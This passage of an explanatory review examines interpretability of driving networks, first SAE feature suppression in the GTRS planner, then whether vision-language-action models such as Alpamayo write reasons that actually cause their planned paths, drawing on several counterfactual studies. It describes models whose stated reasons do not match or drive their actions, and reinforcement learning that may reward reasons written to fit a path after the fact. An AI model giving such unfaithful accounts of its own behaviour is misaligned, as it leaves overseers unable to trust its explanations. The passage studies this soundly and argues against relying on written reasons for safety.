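These scores come from the benchmark, not from the planner's predictions, so the driving did change within the benchmark. The change is large for a network that nobody retrained. The car makes less progress, and in the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, cautious paths replace risky ones.

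The "before" column already includes the SAE, and adding the SAE made the planner slightly worse. Without it, GTRS scores 0.524 overall, so the improvement over the original planner is 0.069, rather than the 0.096 measured from the "before" column.

The SAE's effect on the score is hard to predict from how well it rebuilds the activations:

| Features in the SAE | Active at once | Variance rebuilt | Overall score |
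|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (the one used) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

An SAE that reconstructs 98.1% of the variance lowers the score by a fifth, presumably because the missing 1.9% includes something the planner needs. The largest SAE raises the score by 0.028, to 0.552, although it only copies the activations imperfectly. If that gain is accidental, some of the 0.069 gain might be too. Suppressing three other features of similar strength would be a good check, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't report doing this.

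They also don't say what features 177, 59 and 71 represent. They chose these features for their effect on the predicted scores, so we know that the planner scores higher without them but not what mistake they caused. The features might respond to something irrelevant, or they might make the planner favour progress. In the second case, suppressing them is more like changing a weight in the objective than removing an error.

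### From a feature to a new scenario

Engineers should treat a named feature as a hypothesis to test in simulation. If a nearby car affects the predicted traffic-light score, they can run the planner through all four situations in the earlier red-light example. If the planner runs the red light only when the lane is empty, the feature has helped them find a dangerous shortcut. If it stops at every red light, the link between the car and the score may be harmless, since a queue of cars is real evidence of a junction.

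Engineers could test the iPad planner on a lane change with a motorcycle approaching fast from behind, or with an ambulance that needs to get past. A benchmark without such scenes would give the same score whether or not the planner used its rear camera.

Simulation is also needed because both studies tested planned paths, not continuous driving. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests are open-loop. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM scores a path that the planner commits to in advance. In a closed-loop test, a feature that makes the car brake slightly harder at one moment might make it stop too early, or brake and release repeatedly.

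Before using GTRS without the three features, engineers would need to test it in scenarios where too much caution causes problems, such as joining a motorway or passing a stopped lorry. Its progress score fell by 0.10 without them, and a four-second path is too short to show whether the car would eventually pass the lorry or wait behind it.

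## Whether a driving model's written reasons cause its actions

Some driving networks write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing". Engineers can read this sentence without having to work out what an internal feature responds to. But the network produces the sentence as a second output alongside the planned path, and a plausible reason may have no effect on how the car drives.

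Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model (VLA). It takes camera images, can write text about the scene, and outputs a driving action.

### From camera images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA has released a family of VLAs called Alpamayo. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model works in five steps:

1. An image encoder turns the pictures from several cameras into tokens, which are lists of numbers. A picture of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
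2. A vision-language model receives these tokens along with the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It writes a short explanation, one token at a time, that links a driving decision to its causes.
3. Each layer of this model stores some numbers for every token it processes. This store, called the cache, covers the images, the motion and the new sentence.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the cache to turn random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second.
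5. A formula for the car's motion converts these pairs into positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

In step 4, the action expert uses flow matching. During training, it receives a mixture of a recorded action a and random noise ε, and learns to predict the difference a − ε. If the recorded acceleration was −2 m/s² and the noise was 1, it should predict −3. On the road there is no recorded action, so the action expert starts from noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the difference it predicts. Ten steps of −0.3 take the value from 1 to −2.

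*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found the same order in the released code, where the prompt requires the reasoning first and the path second. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the action expert can use the full cache of the matching layer in the vision-language model. The action expert can therefore compute a path from the images and motion and give the sentence almost no weight, so the order does not prove that the path follows from the sentence.

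### Who wrote the training sentences

The model learns to write reasons by imitating examples. NVIDIA's annotators usually pick a moment about half a second before a recorded driver changes what she is doing. They list what might matter in the two seconds of video before that moment, then watch the next six seconds to see what she did. They classify her decision using a fixed list, with options such as yielding and changing lanes, and write a sentence that links it to its causes. Keeping the later video separate stops them from citing events the driver couldn't have known about. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the examples in a similar way, and people verify about 10% of the total.

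These sentences record what an observer thought made a human driver act. Imitating them teaches the model to write reasons that observers find convincing rather than to report its own calculations. Annotators also follow guidelines that favor the immediate cause, so if a car stops at a red light behind another car, they should name the stopped car and not the light. A model that writes "stop for the car ahead" may only be following this convention, so readers can't tell from the sentence whether the network responded to the light or to the car.

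A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards good reasoning, a good path, and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. However, the model can earn the reward for agreement by learning to write reasoning that fits the path it would have produced anyway.

### Two ways to connect the sentence to the path

Let x be the images and recent motion, z the sentence and a the path. A developer can connect the two outputs in two basic ways, and Alpamayo combines them:

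| Design | Probability of the sentence and path | Role of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Path computed from the text | p(z given x) × p(a given z) | The path depends on x only through the sentence |
| Text and path computed side by side | p(z given x) × p(a given x) | The path can't depend on the sentence |
| Alpamayo | p(z given x) × p(a given z and x) | The path may depend on the sentence |

In the first design, a model might write "stop before the crossing" and pass only those words to a controller with no camera input. The sentence would have to contain everything the controller needs, but it is hard to describe the exact curve around a cyclist in words.

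OmniDrive is an example of the second design because its planner does not receive the written reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, warns that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

In the combined design, training determines how much the sentence influences the action. Suppose the action expert brakes at 2.7 m/s² because of a pedestrian in the image, and adds 0.3 m/s² if the sentence mentions stopping. The sentence then affects the path, but deleting it reduces the braking by only a tenth.

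### True, consistent and causal

A written reason can have three separate properties: it can be true of the scene, agree with the car's path, and have caused that path.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and the car in front brakes for her. A VLA driving the car behind writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and slows down. The sentence is true and matches the path. But if the model computes the text and path in parallel, and its planner responds only to the brake lights in front, the sentence had no effect on the path. With no car in front, the model would write the same true sentence and drive onto the crossing without slowing.

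A sentence can also identify the right cause without being a step in the calculation. If the planner responds to the pedestrian too, the sentence is a correct explanation of the braking, although deleting it would change nothing. Two interventions help to separate these cases:

| How the model computes the path | Edit the sentence | Remove the pedestrian, keep the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| From the sentence | Path changes | Path changes |
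| Side by side, from the pedestrian | No change | Path changes |
| Side by side, from the car in front | No change | No change |

Both are versions of the feature interventions used on other driving networks, applied to text and images.

### Five contradictory reasons in one scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' reasons with contradictory ones. In their test scene, the car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five reasons in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate through, turn left, and turn right. If the car's path depended on the inserted reason, the five paths should have diverged.

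They repeated the test with the images, the motion history or both hidden. These are the effects they report for the two driving models:

| Available to the model | Alpamayo-1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion | None | None |
| Images only | None | None |
| Motion only | None | Some |
| Neither | None | Good |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that inserted reasons barely change a model's path whenever images or motion history are available. This slightly overstates the result for OpenREAD, whose path did change when it had only its motion history. Two general-purpose vision-language models also did not respond to the inserted reasons when they had images, and they produced unusable paths without images.

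A single scene is weak evidence about driving in general. An open junction with a green light leaves little doubt about what to do, so a sentence might matter more in an ambiguous scene. In the last row, with the images and motion hidden, the sentence was the only description of the scene left, and Alpamayo-1.5 still didn't respond to it. Either the model never uses the sentence, or the inserted sentence didn't reach the part that computes the path. The benchmark's standard prompts ask Alpamayo to write its path as text, without using the action expert. If this test used those prompts too, the result may not apply to the model's normal operation.

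The main part of the benchmark tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes. The best model answers 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy is almost uncorrelated with path error (−0.1), so a model's answers are a poor guide to how well it plans. But a comparison between models can't show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning.

### Edited reasons in hundreds of scenes

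Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds for each. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They report that Alpamayo-1.5 went through the reinforcement-learning stage but Alpamayo-R1 did not.

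They edited each model's own reasoning in five ways, left the images alone, and computed a new path. A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the average distance between the two resulting paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, Δ is 0.6 m. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. This table gives each Δ as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras:

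| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Removing the reasoning text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. They may just be reacting to an unfamiliar input, since they normally have this text before they plan. ORION's planner receives only an embedding that the language model produces for planning, not the words themselves.

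Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its written reason moves the path no more than paraphrasing it does, probably because the images already contain the same information. But changing the decision stated in the reason moves the path by 0.5 to 0.6 m on average and by about 2 m at its end, so the reason does affect the path.

The effect is small compared with what the edits should produce. A car that continues at 10 m/s covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, while one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops after 20 m, so changing the decision from "continue" to "stop" should move the end of the path by 44 m if the car fully follows it. Manalu and colleagues also measure how far the path moved but not whether it moved in the direction of the new decision, so some of the 2 m may be unrelated to the instruction.

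Both studies found that the images affect the path much more than the sentence does. They disagree about Alpamayo-1.5, for which Chembu and colleagues found that the sentence had no effect. The larger study deserves more weight here because it covers hundreds of events, has a paraphrase control, and measures the change in metres. A shift of half a metre could also be hard to notice in a plot of five paths.

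Manalu and colleagues also discuss an earlier study that trained driving models with and without written reasoning. In that study, Song and colleagues found that planning could remain strong without the reasoning, and proposed that it is a by-product. But their experiment compared differently trained models, so it couldn't show whether a particular model uses the sentence it has just written.

### Removing the object in the sentence

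Manalu and colleagues next left the text unchanged and used an image editor to erase the object a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects mentioned by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Each model then produced a new sentence and a new path.

None of the new sentences treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that the models use the scene when they write their reasons, and don't just repeat common phrases. But the new path did not always match the new sentence. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The study describes such cases but doesn't count them, so we don't know how common they are.

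The researchers did count how often unedited sentences about moving left or right agreed with the path:

| Model and dataset | Path ends on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's sentences usually agree with its path, but rewriting the decision in them has little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and both the sentences and the path follow it. Agreement that arises this way is not evidence that the sentences caused the path.

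For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicts the path no better than chance. This is surprising for Alpamayo-1.5, whose training rewarded agreement. The measure may partly explain the result, because it considers only whether the path ends on the left or the right. A car that moves slightly right within its lane on a road that bends left can still end up on the left.

### Training for consistent reasons

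In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to give better reasons. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

Foutter and colleagues first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. Path accuracy often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new reasoning was better. They call the link between reasoning and path accuracy inconclusive, which seems right, since some of the groups they compared were small.

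They then trained a separate planner to write a scene description, a justification and a decision before its path. A second network, Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of these pairs is consistent:

- the images and the description,
- the description and the justification,
- the justification and the decision,
- the decision and the path,
- the justification and the path.

The planner's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these five probabilities, minus the average path error. If all five are 0.9, the sum is about −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so a single inconsistent step lowers the reward by about 2.2 points, which slightly more consistency at the other steps can't offset.

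Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 American driving scenarios and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Training reward | Fully consistent outputs | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning judged against an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences in the middle column. The path error rises by about 1% compared with the second method and 4% compared with the first. Google's Gemini model both judged the test outputs and supplied Pinocchio's training labels, so the planner may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. Gemini agreed with most human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair, so the gain is unlikely to come only from Gemini's mistakes.

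This score measures whether the reasons are true of the scene and agree with each other and the path, not whether they caused the path, despite its name. Foutter and colleagues prove that, if the consistency judgements are perfect, a model whose path depends only on its reasoning would pass all five checks. They acknowledge that a model can also pass them all and still compute its path another way. In the example with the pedestrian and the braking car, a description, justification and decision that all mentioned the pedestrian would pass.

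They also used an image editor to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. The planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in only 18.2%, so in many scenes the path changed without any mention of the hazard.

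### Uses for reasons that aren't faithful

Training a model to write reasons may improve its driving even if the finished model hardly uses them. NVIDIA reports that a model trained to write reasons had up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than one trained only on paths. In closed-loop simulation, the model trained to write reasons left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

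Alpamayo's training could explain this. To predict "slow down for the pedestrian", the vision-language model has to represent the pedestrian in its internal numbers, which the action expert can use directly. NVIDIA also prevents the action expert's training from changing the vision-language model, so learning to predict sentences strongly influences what those numbers represent. The benefit could then remain after the sentence is deleted, which would fit the Alpamayo-1.5 result. But that experiment measured how far the path moved when the sentence was deleted, not whether the driving got worse, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

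Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid. They cite OneVL, which replaces the text with a few internal tokens. It scores 88.8 on NAVSIM in 4.5 seconds, while a version that writes out its reasoning scores 88.3 in 6.6 seconds.

Engineers can also use the sentences to sort failures. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 cases of late braking. Engineers could search for the cases where the text mentions a cyclist and look at those first. If the text says "yield to the cyclist" but the car didn't slow down, the model had probably detected her, so engineers could start by checking the planning. If the text doesn't mention her, detection may have failed, but the hazard test shows that the path can depend on something the text leaves out. In either case, engineers would need to rerun the scene with the cyclist removed or moved to find out what the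 path depends on.

### What a safety argument can't take from them

A model's written reasons may mention pedestrians, but that isn't evidence that the car will brake for them. The evidence has to come from the driving, including tests with no other car to follow, and well-written reasons don't justify running fewer of these tests. An update that improves the reasons may not improve the driving, because the two can change independently.

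If the log after a crash contains "green light, continue", investigators still have to rerun the model with the light changed to red to learn whether the colour made the car continue.

NVIDIA suggests that written reasoning could support safety checks while the car is driving. For instance, software could compare each sentence with the path and slow the car when they disagree. This might catch some errors, but on the left-right measure, Alpamayo-1.5 would have triggered the check in 84 of 155 cases. The check would also miss any dangerous path with a matching sentence.

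To rely on a model's written reasons, a developer would have to show that editing them changes the car's path in the way the edited text states, across the conditions in which the car will drive, and that the reasons are true. If a model writes "the light is green" at a red light and drives through because of that sentence, its explanation is faithful even though it is false.
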